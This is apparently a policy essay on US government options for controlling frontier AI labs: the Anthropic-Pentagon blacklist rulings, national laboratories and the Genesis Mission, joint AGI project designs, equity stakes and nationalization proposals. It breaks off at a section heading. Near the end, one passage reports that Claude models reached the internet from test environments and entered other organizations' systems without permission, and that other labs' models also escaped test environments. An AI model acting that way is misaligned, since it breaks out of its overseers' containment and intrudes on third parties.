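Nobody forced Anthropic to supply Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. In that narrow sense, Anthropic kept the right to refuse, though no court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act could override that right. The dispute was over what the government may do to a company that refuses.

Both courts accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from Anthropic. Lin's ruling prevents it from responding to a failed negotiation by trying to damage the company's other business, at least when officials have been so open about their hostility to its views. Future officials could learn to cite only contract terms and operational risk, and to post no insults on social media, which would make a designation harder to challenge as retaliation even in Lin's court.

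The D.C. ruling gives a lab less protection. Before excluding a supplier under § 4713, the defense secretary must normally give it notice and a chance to respond, and must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the secretary can delay the notice by declaring an urgent national security interest. Anthropic complained that Hegseth did so in one "conclusory sentence" and that it first saw the factual basis for the decision on March 19, more than two weeks after he made it. The majority was satisfied that Anthropic got to make its case afterward. It also thought judges should leave the president and the defense secretary to weigh the risks.

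Judges are likely to defer even more in wartime. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. If AGI arrives during a crisis with China and a lab wants to refuse the government, courts will probably act more slowly and cautiously than Lin did.

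### Can a lab lose the Pentagon and keep growing?

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, but the company put its losses from the designation in the billions, so most of the damage must have come from other customers. Anthropic had reason to give a large figure because it was trying to prove harm. But it was also preparing to go public, and companies doing so do not usually want investors to think they are losing billions. Its March court filings were vaguer, describing potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

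Anthropic nevertheless kept releasing frontier models and preparing for a share sale. This is good evidence that a lab can do without military revenue, but much weaker evidence that it could survive the full blacklist Hegseth announced in February.

Hegseth's order covered any commercial activity between Anthropic and a military contractor. Google is a military contractor, and Anthropic's court papers list both Google and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, as affiliates. If officials had enforced the order literally, Anthropic could have lost suppliers of computing power as well as customers, and consumer demand would not have made up for that. Lin blocked the order with a temporary injunction on March 26, four weeks after Hegseth announced it.

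## Could national laboratories host a joint AGI project?

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not direct the people who train it. In a joint project, the government would coordinate the training, perhaps on a government site. Companies and the government already do secret research together at the US national laboratories, three of which design nuclear weapons.

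### How a national laboratory works

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors operate 16 of them. The government owns the land, the buildings and most of the equipment. It sets each laboratory's mission, pays its costs and gives the operator a fee that depends partly on performance. The operator, which can be a university, a company or a joint venture, hires the scientists and manages the work. The University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel, for example, are partners in the venture that runs Lawrence Livermore.

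The government can give the contract to run a national laboratory to a new operator. Los Alamos changed operators in 2006 and again in 2018. Most of the scientists went to work for the new operator, and the weapon designs and supercomputers stayed at Los Alamos. If a frontier lab ran an AGI project on these terms, the government could replace the lab's managers and keep the model weights, the chips and much of the staff. That would come close to nationalizing the project, even though the company would remain private.

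Companies can also work with a laboratory without running it. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, both sides contribute staff and equipment to a shared problem, but the laboratory can't pay the company. Each side keeps the technology it brought. The company can negotiate an exclusive license to what the laboratory invents, while the government keeps the right to use those inventions itself. Companies can also book time on many of the laboratories' supercomputers and other instruments. This is usually free if they publish the results, but they pay full cost if they keep them secret. Neither arrangement gives the government any say over the company's other work.

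### The Genesis Mission

The government's main effort to bring AI companies into the laboratories is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. In the order that created it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the order is about using AI for science and does not mention AGI. It directed the Energy Department to link federal supercomputers, datasets and robotic laboratories into one platform, then use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics that the goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

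The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on one of them. It provided no money, so the work depended on what Congress had appropriated.

The mission has since grown well beyond the Energy Department. In July 2026, the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as grants, so some of the $5 billion may not be new spending. The Energy Department also chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 proposals, a number the mission's leader, Darío Gil, called a department record in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech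 push* (2026).

Companies take part through a consortium that the department established in February 2026. In October, 11 of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google are also contributing.

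OpenAI's pledge is as large as the ceiling on its 2025 Pentagon agreement, but here OpenAI is the donor. The government therefore has less leverage than it would as a paying customer. It can't threaten to take its business elsewhere, and a company that disliked its demands could decline to renew the gift. The companies do get benefits in return, such as contact with the government's scientists and a chance to work with its data.

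The order required the energy secretary to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments, but did not itself settle who owns the results. Under the usual terms of a cooperative agreement, a lab that brings a model to a project still owns it afterward. Providing computing credits or access to tools does not transfer the model's weights either. The government has also gained no shares or board seats through the mission.

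The projects are a long way from building AGI, although the department now calls AI "Super Intelligence". In October it announced 12 larger awards totaling $159 million, or about $13 million each, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One team will simulate a fusion device, another will expand a database of RNA structures, and a third will design chips that can survive in space. Other work under the mission is closer to the laboratories' traditional secrets, including a plan by the Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, to use AI agents to speed up the design and testing of weapon components.

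Gil told Axios that the mission would last only if Congress put more money into scientific research and wrote the mission into law. According to the American Institute of Physics, Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of Congress, welcomed the mission but warned that it would suffer from the administration's cuts to science, including a proposed 7 percent cut to the department's Office of Science for fiscal year 2026. A year after the launch, Gil rejected reports that his office had diverted research money to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The government is struggling to fund AI for science, so it is probably not yet preparing to pay for AGI.

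### Private data centers on federal land

The Energy Department is also offering companies land for their own data centers. In July 2026, it announced a $100 billion campus at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government once enriched uranium (Tamborrino, 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*). The plan includes gas-fired power plants (ABC News, 2026, *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*). The department expects the project to create about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*).

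The same month, the nuclear security agency chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the government made plutonium during the Cold War. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reported a planned power supply of 2 gigawatts, all generated on the site.

Not every site has attracted a deal. The department promoted two locations at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in October 2025 and asked developers for proposals. By August 2026, it was declining to accept them and had shifted its focus to Kentucky and Ohio, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

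An AI company that leases federal land can still train whatever models it likes, unless the lease restricts it. The government could write conditions into the lease, such as security standards for the building or a right to use some of the chips in an emergency. A data center already on guarded federal land would also be easier to turn into a secure government project. But for now the Department of Energy is acting mainly as a landlord, offering AI companies the space and access to power they badly need.

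### Could the laboratories train a frontier model?

The laboratories' own computers are small by the standards of the AI industry. El Capitan, the Livermore machine that ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2025, draws about 30 megawatts and is already in use simulating nuclear weapons. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of IT power in September 2026, more than 30 times as much. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX's AI division.

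Bigger public supercomputers are planned. In October 2025, the Energy Department announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, which would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. If each chip and its supporting equipment used about 2 kilowatts, Solstice would need about 200 megawatts, a fifth as much as Colossus 2.

The gap matters less for a single training run than for a whole research program. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By a rough calculation, Solstice could perform that many in a few weeks. But a frontier AI company also needs computing power for the many experiments before a large run and for running the finished model. The national laboratories also lack the AI companies' engineers and unpublished training methods, which money alone might not buy quickly.

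No federal agency has announced that it is directing the training of a frontier model. The national laboratories use models that companies have already trained. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at the three weapons laboratories. Such a deal can put a copy of the weights on a government machine, but the company still decides how to train the next model.

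The founding order for Genesis calls for computers "capable of supporting large-scale model training", so a president who wanted a public AGI project could build it on the same platform. The president would still need the companies to share what they know.

### What rivals will share

SEMATECH is the best American precedent for a consortium of technology rivals. Fourteen US chipmakers, including Intel and IBM, founded it in 1987 as Japanese companies were taking much of their market. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, and the members matched it. Congress had already reduced the antitrust risk of such ventures with a 1984 law on joint research.

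SEMATECH's members originally planned to develop advanced manufacturing processes together at a shared plant in Austin, Texas. But each member's process was one of its main advantages over the others, so members were reluctant to reveal it. Within a few years, the consortium turned to improving the equipment they all bought. Members could help a supplier build a better machine, or agree on standards for it, without giving away their own methods. Some members were unhappy with this change, and two, Micron and LSI Logic, left in 1992.

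Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimated in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* that the SEMATECH consortium led its members to cut their combined research spending by about $300 million a year, which suggests that they were duplicating less of each other's work. American chipmakers also regained market share in the early 1990s, but it is hard to tell how much SEMATECH contributed because trade policy and the companies' own choices changed at the same time.

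Frontier labs would probably divide their secrets in a similar way. They could share defenses against hackers, tests for dangerous abilities and better designs for data centers, since all of them would benefit and none would lose its advantage over the others. They would probably guard their training methods and model weights, as the chipmakers guarded their processes. Each lab in a voluntary consortium would therefore probably still train its own model, and the consortium would fall short of a joint AGI project. To get the labs to pool their methods, the government would have to offer them a very large reward or take away their ability to compete alone.

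### An allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has proposed a project that would do both. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The partners would first agree to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance, because companies would already have ordered the current one. They would then build a cluster in the United States and train a frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would repeat the process with better chips and more money, deciding each time whether to continue.

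The fourth phase would bring in the remaining private projects. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership. Other companies could buy them once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. Belfield would not ban companies from training frontier models on their own, and a lab that stayed out could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's. Joining would formally be voluntary, but a lab would have to join to stay at the frontier.

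In the last phase, the partnership would offer rivals such as China some assurance about what it was doing. Belfield thinks the risk of espionage is too high to let China join. But the partnership could share some information about its training runs and safety tests, and might eventually allow inspections like those in arms control treaties.

Belfield models the AI partnership on the F-35 fighter jet program. Lockheed Martin leads that program, and allied countries share the cost in return for subcontracts and access to the plane. The program is notorious for delays and cost overruns. In the AI partnership, the US government would consult allies but give them no vote, and their main protection would be the right to leave. That right would give them some leverage because the chip industry depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. But it would protect them less after a training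 run than before one, because allies that left could withhold chips for the next cluster while the US kept the finished model.

Belfield ranked the partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership came first on five, including safety and legitimacy. The national project came first on security, and the private one came first on feasibility, where the partnership came last. These rankings are Belfield's own judgments and don't show how large the differences are. The size of the feasibility gap matters because a project that is much less feasible than the others might never happen, even if it would be safer.

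The argument about cost has also weakened. Belfield expected frontier computing to become so expensive that even the largest companies would struggle to pay for it alone. The paper puts the cost of a 1-gigawatt cluster at $10 billion to $100 billion, and a private company has now built one of nearly that size. The next step in the paper's estimates is a cluster of 3 to 8 gigawatts, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion. Companies might welcome government money at that price, but until then they have little financial reason to give up control.

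The Energy Department and Japan agreed in June 2026 to a $1 billion partnership on Genesis, the closest thing to an allied AI project so far. The partnership is for sharing scientific information, not for training a frontier model together.

### A centralized project that can stop itself

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the government could make such a project less dangerous if it went ahead, but takes no position on whether the project is a good idea.

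Her main answer is to make the project easy to stop. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order an immediate halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis.

The project would also stop by default before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it more access to computers or data. To continue, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the next step is safe enough, and a supermajority of a board of civilian technical experts would have to vote to proceed. Congress would have to give the board this power by law. Hastings-Woodhouse modeled the board partly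 on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites but can only make recommendations.

Researchers do not yet know how to make a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that this would probably force the project to pause. A president who had started the project to beat China probably wouldn't tolerate a long pause. A law would make the board harder to ignore, but Congress could repeal it, and a president could appoint more compliant members.

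Neither proposal would have a national laboratory build AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse would use one for a separate project on verifying international limits on AI, and suggests Sandia, which already works on remote monitoring. But the national laboratories' division of labor would suit either proposal. The government would own the site, and a group of AI labs would operate it.

| Decision right | Belfield's allied partnership | Hastings-Woodhouse's centralized project |
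|---|---|---|
| Start or stop training | US government, after consulting allies and companies | Board approves each stage; president or technical staff can call a halt |
| Hold the weights | The partnership, perhaps with copies at licensed bodies in allied countries | The government project |
| Approve release | US government, after consulting allies and companies | Board rules on technical safety; other officials decide on strategic use |
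| Set terms of use | The partnership, partly through its licensees | Government |
| Take the profit | Companies share in it | Left open |

### Is one project safer than several?

Better security is the most convincing reason to merge the labs. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth to stop the most capable governments. Intelligence agencies could help a single project reach the higher levels. But the necessary measures include intrusive background checks, limits on foreign travel and work in cramped, windowless rooms, which Belfield expects to drive away some researchers and slow down the rest.

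A merger would also put every lab's best methods in one place, so a spy could steal more there than from any single company. The Manhattan Project had tight security, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

A single project would also end the race between American labs. Each lab now has a reason to cut corners if it fears that a less careful competitor will get ahead. A single project could set one danger threshold and stop on reaching it. But it would not ease the race with China and might make it worse. Belfield thinks other countries would find a purely American project more threatening than private labs. Trump's order for Genesis describes the United States as in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI, so a public project under the same leadership might be no more patient than the companies.

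The greatest danger is that whoever controls the project could misuse it. Belfield thinks a merger might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, controlled by a government that already has an army and a police force. Belfield ranks a national project below even a private one at preventing misuse. Allies might make it harder to abuse power secretly, but they could not veto a decision. Hastings-Woodhouse sets most of this problem aside, although limiting the board to technical questions would at least keep it from deciding how to use the model.

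The country would also lose the benefits of competition. Four labs can try different approaches and sometimes find each other's mistakes, while a single project could commit everyone to the same mistake. Customers would have fewer alternatives, and the Pentagon would again depend on one model, as it came to regret doing with Anthropic.

A more limited consortium could avoid some of these drawbacks. The labs could share security and safety testing, as SEMATECH's members shared better equipment, while still training their own models. That would make theft harder without putting all the power in one place, but the labs would still be racing. The Genesis consortium already includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the government could build on that. Expanding it to produce a shared AGI model would take a much larger budget and probably some compulsion. Participants in the Institute for AI Policy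 and Strategy's forecasting workshop gave a consortium only about a 14 percent chance.

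## Would shares or board seats give the government control?

Taking a stake in a frontier lab would be much easier for a government than arranging a joint project, because it would not require merging the lab with its rivals or moving its researchers to a guarded site. But a stake may give the state a claim on the profit, votes at shareholder meetings or on the board, or a veto over particular decisions. The state can hold any of these without the others, as three American cases show.

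### Intel, U.S. Steel and Comsat

In August 2025, the Commerce Department agreed to take up to 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, or 9.9 percent of the company. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would pay $8.87 billion, or $20.47 a share. It had already promised Intel this money as subsidies under the CHIPS Act.

Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no right to inside information. The department must vote for the directors the board nominates and the proposals the board recommends. It may vote freely on only a few matters, such as a proposal that would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

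The deal also included warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. For five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. Intel can still sell the business, but if its stock were trading well above $20, the sale would cost its other shareholders a lot of money, because the government could buy shares at a discount. A lab could issue similar warrants that took effect if it moved abroad or published its model weights.

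Intel warned investors that the US government, its new shareholder, also had "substantial additional powers" over the laws and regulations that affect the company. Those powers probably matter more than the shares. Two weeks before the government agreed to take a stake, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

The U.S. government can veto certain decisions at U.S. Steel through a golden share, which pays no dividend. Trump made the share a condition of approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in June 2025. The lawyers Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) report in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* that U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters, transfer production or jobs abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants. The share also lets the government appoint one independent director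 but carries no other voting rights.

The administration used the veto within three months. U.S. Steel had told 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would stop in November. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive and said that Trump would use the golden share to prevent it. The company reversed course within days, according to Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*. Vetoing a plant closure forces the company to keep the plant running, and a veto over withdrawing a model from military use could similarly force a lab to keep supplying the model.

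Trump holds the golden share in U.S. Steel as president. His *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (November 2025) assigned the share's powers to a Commerce Department official and put one of the department's lawyers on the company's board. The letter calls the choice of director the president's "exclusive right".

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorized Comsat, a for-profit satellite company that would "not be an agency or establishment" of the government. Private investors and telecommunications carriers bought the shares. The president appointed three of the fifteen directors with the Senate's approval, while the carriers and the other shareholders elected six each. The president's appointees could not win a vote alone, but they could decide the outcome if the other two groups disagreed.

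The government's real power over Comsat came from regulation. The Federal Communications Commission approved the technical design of the satellite system, regulated Comsat's rates and had to authorize most new shares and borrowing. If the secretary of state wanted a link to a particular country, the commission had to begin proceedings to require one. The attorney general could take Comsat to court for departing from the policy in the act. Congress could have granted all these powers without having the government appoint any directors. The rules on Comsat's board and stock lapsed in March 2000, according to the U.S. Code.

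### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. The fund would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* quotes OpenAI's aim of giving every citizen a stake, "including those not invested in financial markets".

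Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in a Senate speech on June 1, proposing a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, as Thomson Reuters reported in *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. He published the bill on June 18. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that he estimates would be worth $7 trillion. That figure implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion in all, so he must be counting very large companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic.

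A seven-member commission would manage the fund. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would use its votes to block company decisions that hurt the public.

On June 5, Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that his economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart". White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year, according to press accounts that Deutscher (2026) collected in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. Under this idea, OpenAI would donate the shares.

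On July 2, the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI. According to Moon (2026), he wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5 percent as well. Altman had met Sanders in June, and Sanders told NPR that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the 50 percent plan (*Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*).

Anthropic has kept out of these talks. A source told Reuters in July that the company and the White House had not discussed a government stake (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). Anthropic and the administration both denied any such discussion. The denials don't show whether the company would agree to a stake if the government asked.

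At the end of September, TIME asked Trump whether he would nationalize the frontier labs, and he said no. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By early December, neither the government nor any frontier lab had announced a deal. The government's closest holdings are in suppliers and related industries, including its stake in Intel. In May it also agreed to take shares in nine companies, including IBM, in return for $2 billion in quantum computing grants.

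### What each stake would change

| Stake | Start or stop training | Hold the weights | Approve release | Set terms of use | Take the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake, such as OpenAI's 5 percent or one like Intel's | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Government gets its percentage |
| Sanders's 50 percent | Lab, unless the commission can block it | Lab | Lab, unless the commission can block it | Lab, unless the commission can block it | Public fund gets half |
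| Golden share, adapted to a lab | Lab, unless the veto covers training | Lab | Lab, unless the veto covers release | Lab, unless the veto covers the terms | Existing shareholders |

A passive 5 percent stake would give the government a share of the profit but no control. Even if the shares carried ordinary votes, 5 percent would rarely decide a vote. Trump has not said what rights he would want, but the government's stake in Intel, the example TIME put to him, is passive. Anthropic's present position, with no government stake, leaves control unchanged.

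Sanders's plan could shift real power, though less directly than it seems. Shareholders normally elect directors, who appoint the executives who decide on training runs and product launches. Shareholders usually vote only once a year, while labs release new models every few months. A commission that wanted to stop a release would therefore need the board's support or a special right to intervene.

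Owning half of a company's stock might not bring half the votes, either. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold shares with extra votes. The commission would have limited power at such companies unless the law overrode these arrangements.

A golden share would cost nothing and could give the government more control than either of the other stakes. Officials would only have to add "release of a new model" to the list of decisions that need consent. The president could then block a release even if the government had no claim on the profits and no safety law set out when a refusal was justified. None of the stakes in the table would give the government a copy of the weights. If the lab refused to hand one over, the government would need a contract or a law to get it.

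### Sharing the gains and regulating the companies

Sanders argues that the public deserves a share because AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity". He also wants people to be able to refuse harmful projects. Trump thinks Americans would get rich and would like AI better if they profited from it, as Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'*.

How much money the public would get depends on the size of the stake. In June, when OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, investors were discussing valuations of around $1 trillion. Five percent of a company worth that much would be $50 billion, or less than $400 for each of roughly 130 million American households. If a fund paid out 4 percent of its value a year, each household would receive about $15 a year. Sanders's $7 trillion fund would pay each household about $2,150 a year on the same assumptions.

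The federal government can also share in the gains through taxes. It already takes 21 percent of corporate profit, so owning 5 percent of the shares would add little to its income from a profitable lab. But shares can gain value for years before a company has profits to tax. Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion, nearly seven times what it agreed to invest.

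A government that makes money this way has a reason to protect its investment. If federal testers found that a new model could help people build weapons, delaying its release would protect the public but could also lower the value of a fund that pays every household. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raised this conflict between regulating a company and owning part of it. Sanders's independent commission would partly separate the two jobs, but the president would nominate its members and run the agencies that regulate AI.

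Ownership could also distort competition between labs. If the government had owned part of OpenAI when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, it would have been punishing a rival of its own company. Taking 5 percent of every leading lab, as Altman suggested, would remove the reason to favor one over another, but the government would still have an interest in protecting them all from newcomers.

Ely Sandler, a research fellow at Harvard, makes a broader version of this case in *State Capitalism in America*. He argues that the administration's recent investments could entrench companies such as Intel against new competitors. When a few officials can transform a company's value overnight, they can also enrich friends or trade on what they know. Sandler thinks most of the investments lack a sound legal basis, because Congress never explicitly authorized the departments to spend public money on the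 stock of listed companies. This legal objection is weaker against OpenAI's plan, because the government would not buy the shares. But Congress would still have to authorize payments from the Treasury to households.

Sandler also disputes that a small stake is harmless, describing the government as an activist investor that holds little stock but has great influence over management. The Granite City case supports him, although there the government had a contractual veto. At Intel, the effect of the shares is harder to separate from that of the president's other powers. Officials can already call Altman, though a passive stake in OpenAI might make them feel more entitled to do so.

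### Bostrom's case for wide private ownership

If AI comes from the collective knowledge of humanity, it is not obvious why only Americans should own it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more private companies develop AGI under government rules, and that people and governments from as many countries as possible buy shares in them.

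In his most detailed example, a single American company sells several classes of shares. All shares carry the same kind of claim on profit, but each may have one, ten or a thousand votes, depending on its class. Anyone in the world could buy the one-vote shares, while shares with more votes might go only to founders or to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. Rival governments could also invest, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent per country.

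Under this model, the United States could still ban an unsafe product, halt development of more advanced AI systems or insist on vetting staff. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreign investors to sell. The company could spread its data centers across several countries to make a seizure harder. The government could buy some of the shares, so OpenAI's 5 percent would fit the model. Sanders's tax is the kind of confiscation Bostrom wants governments to rule out.

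Bostrom's main reason is that property rights already work. Courts and investors understand them, whereas a new international body might take years to set up and could fail under pressure. If wealthy and powerful people in many countries owned part of the company, they would have a reason to defend its independence. China might feel slightly less need to race if its citizens and government stood to profit from American success. Bostrom admits that the prospect of profit would not be enough to make rivals give up their own projects today.

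He also argues that private ownership would be fairer than an American national project, which would shut out the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He puts world stock ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would score 0.96.

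The gap is small, and the comparison doesn't show who would gain. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the stock that US households hold in public companies. An American with no savings would have a share in the national project but nothing in Bostrom's company, while a rich investor in Singapore would have a share only in the company. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues they would have even less under the realistic alternatives.

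The promise not to seize the company is the weakest part of the plan. Bostrom himself thinks AGI companies may be more vulnerable to a takeover than defense contractors, because they could earn enormous profits while people blame them for lost jobs. Foreign shareholders would offer little protection if the president believed national security was at stake. Bostrom also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI advances very quickly. The company might then need government representatives on its premises or a board to monitor it constantly, which would bring it close to the arrangements he is trying to avoid.

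Bostrom wrote in June 2025 that the AI industry already roughly resembled his model. It has since moved closer, as SpaceX has sold shares to the public and OpenAI and Anthropic have filed to do so. But no government has made the promises against expropriation that he considers essential.

### Nationalization after a market failure

Selling shares to the public also exposes the labs to a crash. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the government should be ready to take over the two companies if the market crashes. They say the companies could be valuable to the public even if they never make a lasting profit. Lasting profits may be hard to make because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months. Competing models also perform similarly,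 and Chinese and open-weight developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

The proposal would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centers would become utilities with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil service salaries. The government would stop pursuing AGI and concentrate on making AI useful.

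A crash would remove some of the usual obstacles to nationalization, since the companies would be cheap and their owners might welcome a buyer. A takeover after a crash would also have more precedent in the United States than one in good times. Sandler notes that the government rescued Lockheed and Chrysler in the 1970s and many banks in 2008, whereas buying into healthy companies is new.

But the condition has not been met. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, although its growth had reportedly stalled. The argument also weakens the case for its own remedy, because if free models are nearly as good, the public would lose less from OpenAI and Anthropic closing. The best researchers could leave for Google or Meta, which can fund AI research from their other businesses.

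Aschenbrenner expects the government to step in because AI has become too powerful to leave in private hands. Schneier and Sanders want it to step in if investors decide that AI does not pay. That is much less likely to happen around the time a lab builds AGI. Even if it did, the government would own two labs that had given up the race, while Google and SpaceX could continue.

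## Can the labs stay private under ordinary regulation?

The frontier labs are private companies now, and the simplest forecast is that they will still be private when one of them builds AGI. The government would regulate them much as it regulates airlines or drug makers. Some people predict this outcome and others recommend it, but only the prediction competes with Aschenbrenner's forecast.

### Why a takeover might never come

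In mid-2024, one of Aschenbrenner's critics accepted his main premises that spending on AI would grow a hundredfold, that this would produce AGI, and that AGI would be essential to military power. The critic denied that a government project would follow, because the same reasoning would have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Electricity spread fast and no modern army can do without it, yet private companies generate most of it. Private companies also make most steel, explosives and computers. The government is just a customer for these goods, and often not the largest one.

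Governments can allow this because they guard secrets at the end of the production process. A country with electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers who understand them. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of the supply chain. On this view, a general AI model is an early input, like electricity. The military makes it useful by adding classified data and its own tools, which it can keep secret while the lab sells the model to everyone else.

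The prediction therefore depends on how much a military has to add to a general model to make it useful in war. In 2024 it had to add a lot. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of the problems on a software engineering test, while Devin, a product that added tools and instructions to a model, solved 14 to 23 percent.

That gap has narrowed, at least in hacking. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments. No military had added anything to these models. Electricity is also a poor comparison when it comes to theft, because a spy who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, not just some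 of its output.

Governments also control the military uses of private goods without owning the manufacturers. An American company needs a federal license to operate a satellite that photographs the Earth, and the government can order it to stop photographing a war zone. When the United States went to war in Afghanistan in 2001, officials found it easier to pay one company about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to its pictures of the country.

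This fits Cheng and Katzke's expectation that officials will prefer cheaper tools to a takeover. But the method worked because few companies sold such pictures and few customers wanted them. To keep a frontier model to itself, the government would have to outbid all of a lab's other customers.

Adam Thierer argues that the labs should stay private, whatever officials are likely to do. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing. (Cheng and Katzke also count regulation as soft nationalization, and Thierer would accept some of it.) He sees competition as a way to discover which ideas work. If the government co-owned the labs, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches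 to support. Thierer would rather deal with AI's risks through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

He may be right about the costs, but his argument supports a forecast only if officials agree with him. The administration took its stake in Intel despite similar objections.

### What state laws require

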